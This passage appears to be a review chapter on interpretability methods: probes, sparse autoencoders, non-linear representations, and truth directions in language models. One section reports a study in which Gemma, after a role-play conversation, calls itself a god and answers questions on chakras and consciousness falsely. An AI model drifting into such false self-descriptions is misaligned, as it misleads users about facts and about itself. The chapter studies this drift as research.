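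Testing on fresh data rules out most of these probes, but a probe can still pass by relying on something else that also accompanies the property in the fresh data. Researchers address this by designing experiments in which they already know part of the answer. They plant a property in the inputs, train a network on a process whose correct predictions they can calculate, or generate artificial activations from directions they chose.

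### Properties planted in images

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) added a known property to some of the images in each of two medical datasets. They printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a set of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, and brightened 20% of the images from one of five age groups in a set of 12,611 hand X-rays. They also generated a third dataset of bird images in ten classes, each defined by one part, such as a yellow beak of a particular shape, while the other parts varied at random. They trained three standard image-recognition networks (VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0) on each dataset.

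Since they controlled the property, they could run the same image through a network with and without it. The difference between the two activations,

hᵢ = a(image i with the property) − a(image i without it)

is the direction along which the network writes the property for that image. The researchers gave each candidate direction two scores. One was its cosine with hᵢ, averaged over the images, and the other was the AUROC of its readings. The candidates were the mean difference and the weights of four kinds of linear classifier: lasso, ridge and logistic regression, and a support vector machine.

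In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, and on all three sets of images, the mean difference was closer to the true direction than the support vector machine's weights were. The support vector machine better separated images with the property from images without it. The other classifiers and networks showed the same trends, as we would expect from the theorem on filters and patterns.

The cosine test somewhat favours the mean difference, because the average of the hᵢ is also a difference between two averages, taken over the same images with and without the property. A mean difference computed from separate images estimates the same quantity with more noise. The result shows that the estimate works on realistic images, but the mean difference's advantage over the classifiers is unsurprising.

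The classifiers align less well with the pattern partly because of how their weights respond to scale. Suppose that the mean difference and a classifier's weights both point along (1, 1), and that we multiply the first entry of every activation by 10. The mean difference becomes (10, 1), which is correct because the activations now move ten times as far in that entry. An unregularised logistic regression compensates by dividing its first weight by 10, which gives (0.1, 1). Its readings stay the same, but its weights are now 79 degrees away from the pattern. Pahde and colleagues prove the general rule. In their experiments, rescaling the entries before training improved the classifiers' alignment, but not enough to match the mean difference.

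The bird images can also be used to test whether a network uses a direction, because the network can tell the classes apart only by the parts that define them. The researchers took the dot product of each direction with the gradient of the class score, which gives the rate at which the score changes as the activation moves slightly along the direction. If the network uses the direction, this rate should have the same sign on nearly every image. Directions computed as mean differences gave the same sign throughout in all three networks, but directions taken from classifier weights did so only in ResNet18.

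A more practical test is to remove a shortcut. A network trained on images where only melanomas have timestamps may learn to diagnose melanoma from the timestamp. Pahde and colleagues trained each network a little further with a penalty on the square of that same dot product, which discourages the output from depending on the reading, and then measured accuracy on test images that all had the planted property. The table shows only the best of the four classifiers in each row, which favors the classifiers.

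| Planted property and network | No correction | Best classifier direction | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp, VGG16 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Timestamp, ResNet18 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Timestamp, EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Brightness, VGG16 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Brightness, ResNet18 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Brightness, EfficientNet-B0 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

The mean difference did best in five of the six cases. The exception was ResNet18 on brightened X-rays, where the researchers suggest that other, legitimate signals may have been correlated with the brightness direction. The correction sometimes also lowered accuracy on images without the planted property. With the mean difference, ResNet18's accuracy on skin images fell from 0.84 to 0.76 and EfficientNet-B0's on X-rays from 0.79 to 0.74. The classifier directions lowered it by at most 0.02 for ResNet18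 and not at all for EfficientNet-B0. For VGG16 on X-rays, however, the mean difference left accuracy at 0.78, while three of the four classifier directions reduced it to between 0.69 and 0.72. The researchers also tested the correction on band-aids, which, unlike the planted timestamps, really occur in the skin photographs. All the directions gave similar accuracy there, partly because two of the three networks hardly relied on band-aids.

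### Why an unregularised probe favours quiet directions

The image experiments mostly compare a direction with where the network encodes a property. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) ask whether the network uses the direction, for numerical properties such as birth year. To explain why probes go wrong, they start from the weight that regression gives each part of the activation.

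Let f be the target and take the activations on n inputs, with the average subtracted from both. Describe each activation by its readings along the *principal components*, which are perpendicular directions chosen so that the readings along any two of them are uncorrelated over the dataset. Write zᵢⱼ for the reading of activation j along component i. Ridge regression finds the weights wᵢ that minimise

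Σⱼ (Σᵢ wᵢzᵢⱼ − fⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ wᵢ²

The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second penalises large weights. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares, the unregularised probe.

Multiplying out the square produces products of readings along different components. These sum to zero over the dataset because the readings are uncorrelated, so we can find the weight for each component separately. Dropping the index i, we minimise

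Σⱼ (wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

and setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = Σⱼ zⱼfⱼ / (Σⱼ zⱼ² + λ) = cov / (var + λ/n)

Here cov is the covariance of the component's readings with the target, and var is the variance of the readings.

A component unrelated to the target has zero true covariance with it, but in a sample of n inputs the measured covariance is typically about σ_v σ_f /√n, where σ_v is the standard deviation of the readings and σ_f that of the target. Least squares divides this by σ_v², which gives a weight of about σ_f /(σ_v √n). This weight grows without limit as the variation along the component shrinks. With a penalty, the divisor cannot fall below λ/n, so the weight goes to zero as the variation does.

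This can ruin a probe's direction without hurting its accuracy. Suppose that a loud component has variance 100 and a covariance of 8 with a target of variance 1, while a quiet component has variance 0.0001 and, on 10,000 inputs, a chance covariance of 0.0001 with the target. Least squares gives them weights of 0.08 and 1, so the probe points 85 degrees away from the loud component. The loud component still supplies nearly all of the accuracy, because a component accounts for cov²/var of the target's variance, which is 0.64 for the loud one and 0.0001 for the quiet one. With a penalty of λ/n = 1, the weights become 0.079 and 0.0001, and the probe points almost exactly along the loud component.

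If two inputs differ by 20 along the loud component, interchanging along the least-squares direction moves that component by only 0.13. We multiply the difference by the direction's loud entry, about 0.08, once when we take the reading and again when we write it back. Nearly all of the edit goes into the quiet component, which the network may not use at all.

When λ is very large, every weight is proportional to the covariance, so the direction is the pattern (for a yes/no property, the mean difference). Ridge regression therefore covers the whole range between filter and pattern. The pattern has a weakness too, because chance covariance grows with σ_v and so distorts the pattern most along the components with the largest σ_v.

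### A process whose beliefs we can calculate

To judge an intervention, an experimenter has to know what the output should become. Emneby and colleagues know this because they use a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unobserved states and emits a visible symbol at each step. Their model has three states and three symbols. In its usual form, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. Each state emits its own symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.075.

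An observer who sees only the symbols can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probabilities of the three states, which together are called the *belief*. If the states start out equally likely, seeing symbol A once gives the belief (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). The belief determines the best prediction of the next symbol. The next state is A's with probability 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.05 ≈ 0.77, so the next symbol is A with probability 0.77 × 0.85 + 0.23 × 0.075 ≈ 0.67. A researcher who edits the belief inside a network can therefore calculate how its prediction should change.

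The experiment used a four-layer transformer of width 64 that Shai and colleagues had trained on this process in 2024. They had found that linear probes could recover the belief from it almost perfectly, but had not tested the directions by intervention. Emneby and colleagues ran every sequence of one to eight symbols through the network and weighted each by its probability, so there was no sampling error. They recorded the activation at the final normalisation step and fitted directions to it by least squares, by ridge regression with a range of penalties, and by distributed alignment search, which trains a direction on the results of interventions. They kept the ridge probe whose interventions worked best. A belief's three probabilities add up to one, so it has two degrees of freedom, and each method yields a plane instead of a single direction.

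They then edited activations to move the reading from one of three starting beliefs to each of 496 target beliefs, and compared the network's next-symbol probabilities with the correct ones. The *intervention loss* is the mean squared difference between the two sets of probabilities.

### Birth years in Llama-2

The second testbed is the language model Llama-2-7B. Emneby and colleagues gave it 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", about people born between 1900 and 1999, and recorded the layer 8 activation at the last token of the name. The model's next token is the digit for the decade. Averaging the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities, gives an expected decade between 0 and 9.

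The experiment tested a direction by interchange. For a person born in, say, the 1920s, it replaced the reading along the direction with the reading from someone born in the 1980s, then checked whether the expected decade moved from 2 towards 8. The intervention loss is the mean squared distance between the expected decade and the second person's true decade. Heinzerling and Inui had already found directions in this setting that change the model's answers, so if a probe's direction fails, the failure is due to the probe.

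In both testbeds the probe that decoded best was useless for intervention:

| Network and fitting method | Decoding error | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to the intervention-trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov model, least squares | 0.0000946 | 0.214 | 0.0000000116 | 89.8° |
| Markov model, ridge | 0.00399 | 0.00195 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| Markov model, trained on interventions | 0.00321 | 0.00188 | 9.72 | 0° |
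| Llama-2-7B, least squares | 0.0671 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B, ridge | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B, trained on interventions | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

On the Markov model, the least-squares probe had a decoding error about 40 times smaller than the ridge probe's but an intervention loss about 110 times larger. On Llama, the least-squares probe's intervention loss was 13.7, the same as leaving the activation unchanged. The direction trained on interventions was the worst of the three at reading birth years. Its error was 0.689 on a target scaled to variance 1, so its readings account for only 31% of the variation, compared with 93% for least squares on the same data.

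A direction trained to reduce the intervention loss is expected to have a low intervention loss. The ridge result is more informative because each ridge probe is trained only to decode. The interventions only helped choose among about a dozen trained probes, and the chosen probe was within 30 degrees of the intervention-trained direction in both networks. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always within a few degrees of perpendicular, so an angle of 26.3 degrees cannot be chance.

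Testing on new data does not reliably expose the problem. It did for the Llama probes, which were trained on 80% of the prompts. The least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 on those prompts to 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. But on held-out sequences from the Markov model, the least-squares probe still had less than a tenth of the ridge probe's error (0.00043 against 0.0049), even though its direction still had no effect on the output. Some covariance with the belief evidently recurs from sample to sample along directions that the network does not use. The paper does not establish where this covariance comes from.

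On the Markov model, one component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. On Llama, the weight was spread over many components, and interchange along the heaviest of them, one at a time, barely changed the predicted decade. Components that have no effect individually might still have one in combination, so the researchers ran distributed alignment search within the 100 components that carried the most weight. It found no direction that changed the output. The check is incomplete for Llama because these 100 components hold only about a third of the squared weight. The corresponding check on the Markov model covered over 99.9% of it.

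The formula also helps explain why more regularisation isn't always better. On Llama, the ridge direction moved closer to the intervention-trained one as λ grew, then away again once λ became too large. The highest-variance component of these activations has a variance of 25,570. With 8,000 prompts and a target of variance 1, its chance covariance is typically √25,570/√8,000 ≈ 1.8. A useful component with variance 4 and a correlation of 0.5 with birth year has a covariance of only 1, so the noise would outweigh it in the pure covariance direction. Dividing by var + λ/n with a moderate λ limits the noise from both the highest-variance and the lowest-variance components. This qualifies the image results, where the mean difference generally did better. With few examples and some very high-variance components, a moderately regularised probe may point closer to the direction the network uses.

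This workshop paper tests only one small network and one language model. Its theory covers regression on numerical targets, whereas most probes are logistic classifiers. It proves that least squares is prone to a particular failure, but not that ridge regression finds the directions a network uses. Inert directions are also easy to find in the Markov test, because the activation there feeds only the scores of three symbols. Normalisation aside, at most three of its 64 dimensions can affect the output. The researchers chose the penalty λ by intervention loss, which requires being able to intervene and knowing the right outcome. They do not report whether choosing it by held-out decoding error, the common practice, would have worked as well.

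Even the best direction gave only partial control over Llama. A loss of 6.42 means the expected decade typically missed the target by two and a half decades. Some of that error may reflect gaps or inaccuracies in what Llama learned, since the comparison uses people's true birth decades rather than Llama's predictions.

### Dictionaries tested against known directions

Sparse autoencoders learn directions without labels, so they can score well with the wrong directions even more easily. The usual score is *explained variance*, the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a high score means that the autoencoder has learned the true directions. They drew 3,200 random unit vectors in 100 dimensions and made artificial activations by adding about 20 of them at a time,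 with strengths around 1. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of directions, both in total and per activation, and counted a true direction as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine of at least 0.8 with it.

When all the directions occurred equally often, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of the three found only 3 out of 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, allows a fixed number of active entries on every input, and it recovered 99.9% of the directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to happen in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

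With 20 active directions and typical cosines of 1/√100, interference adds an error of about 0.45 to a reading whose true value is about 1, so even the true directions would make poor detectors here. TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that recovery was still possible, and that the experimenter could not have used explained variance to identify which of the other dictionaries were wrong.

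Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger and more realistic test, *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. Each direction represents a property, and about 34 are active at a time. Some properties tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, just as every golden retriever is a dog. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend a dictionary with only 4,096 entries because they expect a real model to have more properties than any dictionary can hold.

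The best autoencoders reached an F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting the properties that their entries matched. F1 combines the fraction of alarms that are correct with the fraction of true cases that raise an alarm, and its maximum is 1. Logistic-regression probes trained with labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent properties. These scores measure only detection, not whether the probes' weights lie along the true directions, and the theory of filters gives us reason to doubt that they do.

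When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strengths of the properties more variable, every type of autoencoder matched the true directions better but detected the properties worse. Strong occurrences make a direction easier to identify, while weak ones are easily lost in the interference. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) therefore scores direction recovery and detection separately, comparing dictionary vectors with the true directions by cosine similarity and the entries' activity with the true activity by F1 score.

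Better reconstruction can even accompany worse recovery of the directions. Matching-pursuit autoencoders choose their active entries one at a time, always taking the one that best fits what remains of the activation. They explained more variance than any other type in the benchmark but recovered directions poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same properties in fewer dimensions, these autoencoders explained more variance and recovered the directions less well. Directions overlap more in fewer dimensions, which makes it easier to rebuild an activation from the wrong ones.

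The linear representation hypothesis is true by construction in both benchmarks, so a method cannot fail there because a property has no fixed direction. A method that succeeds may still fail on real activations, because they may not fit the hypothesis and nobody knows how many properties or how much overlap would be realistic. The artificial activations also don't feed into a network, so these tests cannot show whether a network uses a direction.

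### Trained networks with partly known contents

A transformer trained on lists of chess moves has to keep track of the board to predict legal moves, so the experimenter knows the true position, though not the directions that represent it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment on such a network by Karvonen and colleagues. Linear probes scored 0.98 out of 1 both at classifying individual properties of the board and at reconstructing the whole position. The best sparse autoencoders scored 0.48 at classification and 0.85 at reconstruction. Autoencoders trained on a network with random weights scored only 0.11 and 0.01, so most of the success depended on what the chess network had learned.

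Even when the true position was known, methods could score well by relying on information that merely correlated with it. In an early layer, where probes found little information about the board, autoencoders still scored 0.52 at reconstructing it. The score fell to 0.01 when the researchers ignored pieces on their starting squares, which are easy to guess without following the game. Probes on the random network reached 0.89 for whether a player could still castle, because that depends heavily on how many moves the players have made.

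In ordinary language models, an experimenter can at least know how a particular output should change. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a book to someone, which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". They described each sentence by three facts: the repeated name, the other name, and their order. Using labels for these facts, they computed a vector for each possible value and confirmed that swapping these vectors controlled the model's answer. They then used these vectors as the standard for judging autoencoders. Because an autoencoder's dictionary may divide up the information differently, they changed whichever entries worked best for each sentence, and compared the result with replacing the whole activation with one from a sentence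 that had the desired facts.

The autoencoders contained entries that corresponded to the facts, but these controlled the answer less well than the labelled vectors did. When two facts both affected the answer, the autoencoders tended to learn only the one with the larger magnitude, even if the difference was slight. They also split yes/no facts into many entries with no clear meaning. Makelov and colleagues reproduced both faults in toy models, which suggests that they come from the method rather than from a peculiarity of GPT-2.

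When no part of the right answer is known, researchers can still test how well a deliberately wrong dictionary scores. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from Gemma-2-2B with some parts held at random values. In one version, each dictionary vector had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These restricted autoencoders scored almost as well as normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts with a few entries (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on targeted edits (0.73 against 0.72).

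The restriction still leaves the dictionary vectors considerable room to learn. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to a random one can have a cosine of 0.6 with a meaningful direction, whereas random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.02. Even when the dictionary vectors are fixed, the reading vectors can learn, so a good detection score may come entirely from them. Still, the results mean that good scores on these measures are not enough to show that a dictionary's directions are meaningful. The task with names seems to separate trained dictionaries from random ones better. Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries frozen at random values approach trained ones on several standard measures but are worse at controlling a specific task through changes to a few entries.

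## Properties that one fixed direction does not capture

The linear representation hypothesis, which is assumed in the artificial benchmarks, has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that networks represent every property they use as a direction, and the weak version is that they represent some properties that way. Lee and colleagues, who credit the distinction to Smith, point out that the two versions fare differently as hypotheses.

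One counterexample refutes the strong hypothesis, provided that the network uses the property in question. A curved arrangement of activations is not enough to show this. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, mention a U-shape that other researchers had found in GPT-2's activations for the numbers from 0 to 100, and that turned out to play no causal role. A single well-tested direction confirms the weak hypothesis, and no number of failures can refute it, because the hypothesis is only that some properties have directions. It therefore gives a researcher no reason to expect a direction for a new property.

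### Weekdays on a circle

Suppose that a network places the seven days at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and each day a seventh of a turn after the last. The readings along the two axes are:

| Day | Along (1, 0) | Along (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
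| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Along (1, 0), Tuesday and Sunday have the same reading, as do Wednesday and Saturday, and Thursday and Friday. Along (0, 1), all seven readings differ, but Tuesday and Wednesday are only 0.19 apart although their points are 0.87 apart, so a little noise would make them hard to distinguish. No direction in the plane separates every pair of days by more than 0.19. Sorting the days by their readings along (0, 1) also puts them in the wrong order: Saturday, Sunday, Friday, Monday, Thursday, Tuesday, Wednesday. Readings along both directions together easily identify every day.

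Interventions along one direction fail too. Projecting out (1, 0) leaves the second column of the table, from which a classifier could still recover the day. Adding one fixed vector can't move every day forward by two, because "two days later" is a rotation. The step from Monday to Wednesday is (−1.22, 0.97). Adding it to Thursday gives (−2.12, 1.41), which is well outside the circle and closer in angle to Thursday than to any other day.

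Engels and colleagues found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They reasoned that a sparse autoencoder's dictionary needs many vectors at small angles to one another to cover a circle, so they grouped dictionary vectors with high cosine similarity. They then rebuilt each activation from one group's vectors alone and looked at the principal components of the result. In one group, the second and third components showed the weekdays in order around a circle. The first component measured how strongly the group responded, so the full shape is more like a cone. Another group showed a circle of months, and a third, in GPT-2, showed a circle of the years of the twentieth century.

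Any two one-dimensional properties together span a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a way to tell whether a property is itself two-dimensional. They call a property *reducible* if some rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, like breeds of dog. A circle meets neither condition. However the axes are rotated, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values. Real data meet these conditions only to a degree, so the researchers scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by how far each was from reducible. The groups for days, months and years, which they had already picked out by eye, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

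These scores describe only the shape. To test whether the models use it, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday problems correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 similar problems about months, Mistral answered 125 correctly and Llama answered 143. GPT-2 answered 8 of the 49 weekday problems correctly, about as many as it would by guessing, so its circle is not evidence that it calculates with weekdays.

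For the intervention, they reduced the activation at the day's token to its five leading principal components and fitted a linear map from these to the day's point on the circle. They then moved the activation to a different day's point and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as substituting the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. This intervention usually worked better than substituting the five components and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

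The edit erases whatever else the activation at that token held about the day, so the plane must hold enough information for the task. The experiment had no single-direction baseline, but a further test makes up for this. The researchers placed the activation at points all over the plane, on and off the circle, and found that Mistral's answer depended on the angle, which the projection onto any single direction does not determine.

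The autoencoder's plane, found without any weekday labels, worked nearly as well at layer 8 as the plane fitted there. It also worked at layer 6, where the plane fitted at layer 8 had no effect. In Mistral, intermediate times also fell where they belong, with "very early on Monday" displaced towards Sunday.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circle of months to a regularity in text: how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. The paper proves that word embeddings trained on such statistics arrange the months in a circle, and the circle remains even when every sentence that mentions two months is removed. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and derives other shapes,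 including a sphere for celestial objects. On this account, the shape depends on the property, and there is no general reason for it to be a line.

### Spirals and magnitudes

Numbers combine a line with several circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, model the activation for a number n as a fixed matrix times the list

n, cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

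which describes a spiral, or helix, with four periods. A reading along the line gives the number's rough size. The period-10 circle gives its last digit, which 7, 17 and 27 share.

To test the helix, researchers ran GPT-J on an addition problem with one number changed, then inserted the activation that the helix predicts for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the original answer's logit by 7.21. Inserting the real activation raised it by 8.34, the activation's nine leading principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial fit with no circular components by 3.09. On three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the principal components, so it leaves out some of what the network uses.

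A plane or a few extra dimensions can accommodate circles and spirals, but the magnitude-based representation in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) is harder to accommodate. Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running state, learned to repeat the sequence by storing the token at each position at a different magnitude. These magnitudes form layers, and any direction cuts across several of them, so this is called an "onion representation". Networks with 48 or 64 units found only this solution, while those with 128 or more gave each position its own linear subspace. This refutes the strong linear representation hypothesis for neural networks in general, but it is weak evidence about large transformers.

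### Whose piece, or which colour?

A property can also look non-linear because the experimenter has defined it differently from how the network represents it. The best-known case is a transformer trained to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game in which one player places black discs and the other white. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that non-linear probes could recover the board from the network's activations and that linear probes did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes worked on the same network when each square was labelled as empty, holding a disc of the player about to move, or holding an opponent's disc.

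| Probe and labels | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2–75.0% |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 63.4–98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9–99.6% |

Always guessing the most likely state for each square at that point in the game scores 61.8%, so the first linear probe learned very little from the earliest layer.

Linear probes struggle with colour because it is a product of two properties. Let s be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if not, and let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black when st = 1, so (s, t) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for black discs and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for white discs. If all four cases are equally common, both colours average (0, 0), and by the theorem on erasure no linear predictor can beat a constant guess. A non-linear probe can recover the colour by multiplying s by t. The ceiling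 of 75% is consistent with this. Averaged over a full game, about 47% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised empty squares perfectly and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 73%.

Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network used the new directions. They added the "mine" or "yours" direction at every layer to flip a disc, and compared the predicted moves with those legal on the altered board. Errors averaged 0.10 per position, against 2.72 without the edit and 0.12 for the earlier, more elaborate method based on the non-linear probe. They also found evidence that the network writes to the "empty" direction, since the vectors with which first-layer attention heads record that a square has been played had an average cosine of −0.86 with it. Few directions have passed tests of whether they track a property, whether the network writes to them and whether it uses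 them. However, late in the game the network often settled on the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board, so it does not rely on the board alone.

Later work supports this result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found accuracies of 90.8% to 99.5% with the same labels. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) studied seven language models trained on the game and concluded that all of them learned the board's layout.

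Negation seems to create a similar product in ordinary text. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect from layer 4. But in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated versions was close to 0, so they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. We would expect this if the early layers represented whether "Paris" and "France" belong together but had not yet accounted for the "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both forms.

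### Directions that reverse during a conversation

For a chatbot, the input keeps growing, and a direction that was right at the start may not stay right. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, examined this in Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google. They wrote yes/no questions, half with "yes" as the true answer, and fed the model each question with both answers. Logistic regression on the activation at the word "Yes" or "No" then gave a direction for factuality. They summarised its performance by a margin,

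margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

summed over the questions q, where φ is the probe's score. A negative margin means that the probe tends to rate false answers as more factual than true ones.

After a short prompt in which the user announced an "opposite day" and the model gave two wrong answers to match, the direction ranked false answers to unrelated science questions above true ones. The probe may have learned only which answer was expected, so the researchers retrained it with opposite-day prompts included, on which it had to follow the truth even when the expected answer was wrong.

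They then replayed two prepared conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which it describes the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin on general questions stayed roughly the same. On questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", it became negative. The flip appeared at nearly every layer where the probe worked at all. Lampinen and colleagues show the margins only as graphs, but the model's own answers changed in parallel:

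| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The figures are the shares of questions that the model answered correctly.

Several variations suggest that the direction follows the role the model is playing. When the script had two models argue about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth with the speaker. A science-fiction story on a similar theme, clearly presented as a story, had much less effect. One extra exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the chakra readings part of the way back. It made no difference whether Gemma had written its side of the consciousness conversation or the researchers had supplied it. None of this requires the model to have changed its mind about qualia. (The "true"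 answers on consciousness are themselves open to dispute, which is why the chakra conversation is the clearer test.)

A direction fitted on short prompts can therefore pass a sensible test, such as general science questions asked late in the conversation, and still misjudge the statements under discussion. Moving the threshold would not help, because the two kinds of question need opposite signs. The effect of an intervention can also reverse with context. A direction that biased the model towards "yes" in an empty context biased it towards "no" after the chakra conversation, though not after the one about consciousness.

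The evidence covers only a few conversations, and the size of the effect varies by model. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma behaved much like the larger one, the 4-billion-parameter version changed little, and opposite day was the only test on which Qwen3 14B was reliable enough to include. The main experiment also cannot show whether the network uses the direction, because the probe reads the activation after the answer has appeared. Fitting on longer contexts may help. In *DIAL* (2026), a steering paper, putting earlier conversation turns before half of the training requests kept the method's score at 1.33 or more over ten turns. Without them, the score was 0.75 at the tenth turn.

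### What defenders of linearity can reply

A single direction can summarize part of a curve well. In the weekday example, the readings along (0, 1) for Sunday, Monday and Tuesday are −0.78, 0 and 0.78, which are in the right order and evenly spaced. Someone who only needed to tell those three days apart could use this direction without noticing that the days lie on a circle. The even spacing ends at Wednesday, whose reading of 0.97 is barely above Tuesday's.

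Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested whether such local directions carry over from one kind of picture to another in 46 image-recognition networks. They matched similar pictures that differed in one respect, such as showing two or three of something, and checked whether the differences between their activations pointed the same way. Within one kind of picture, such as handwritten digits or raised fingers, they detected a common direction in 99.1% of tests, but a direction from one kind applied to another in only 52.2%. The change from young to old carried over between faces and hands in 94.6% of tests, while the change from dry to wet did so between subjects in only 18.3%.

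"Detected" here means only that the alignment was better than for random pairs. CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, passed every cross-picture test for two against three, but its average cosines were only 0.08 to 0.29 across kinds of picture, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within them. Networks with stronger local directions also tended to have more widely shared ones, so the fragmentation may be partly a weakness of older or less broadly trained models.

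The second reply is to replace the line with a plane or a larger subspace. All the operations still work, with two or more dot products instead of one. Engels and colleagues accept this and call their circles linear because they lie in a low-dimensional subspace. They propose that an activation is a sum of many such low-dimensional parts, most of them inactive on any one input. This still treats activations as sums and drops only the claim that each part is a line. But the number of dimensions must be low for this to be informative, since every representation lies in some subspace if we allow as many dimensions as the activation has.

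Defenders can also point to the many properties that pass linear tests. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists sentiment, political leaning, refusal, book release dates and the locations of places. The theory of Karkada and colleagues covers both these locations and the circular arrangement of months. Engels and colleagues found few circles they could interpret, and do not know whether such circles are rare or their method misses them. The published cases cannot show how common linear representations are, because researchers chose most of the properties hoping to find one.

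Yes/no linear probes can also succeed for every value of a property that no single direction captures as a whole. In the weekday example, a threshold of 0.8 on the reading along (1, 0) identifies Monday perfectly, and the same threshold works for each of the other days if the direction is rotated to point at that day.

### What a claim of linearity has to name

Lee and colleagues conclude that "Is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question, and that a testable claim must name the model, the place in the network, the property and the dataset. As an older example of how results depend on the dataset, they note that GloVe word embeddings solved 75% of the analogies ("a is to b as c is to what?") in one collection but under 30% in a larger one. The relation also matters. In the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, other researchers found a linear map from countries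 to their capitals but none from companies to their chief executives, apparently because countries and their capitals occur together more often in the training text.

Under one definition, a layer with activation vector a represents a property linearly if some matrix W and vector b let Wa + b estimate the property's value with an average error no larger than a stated tolerance. Testing whether the network uses the property still requires a separate intervention.

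Whether a property meets the definition depends partly on how we describe the property. Lee and colleagues list the circle of weekdays as a counterexample to the strong hypothesis. But if we define the value as the day's point on the circle, a linear map recovers it, and Engels and colleagues used such a map to locate the plane for their intervention. If we define the value as one of seven categories, linear scores pick the right one every time in the noise-free example. If we number the days from 0 to 6, the best linear estimate accounts for only 66% of the variance.

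## Detection tested on new text and in deployed monitors

A detector's labelled examples specify the property it is meant to detect. A probe trained on true and false statements may respond to truth, to what most people believe, or to how probable the wording is, because these usually coincide. To find out which, researchers have to test the probe on text where they do not coincide.

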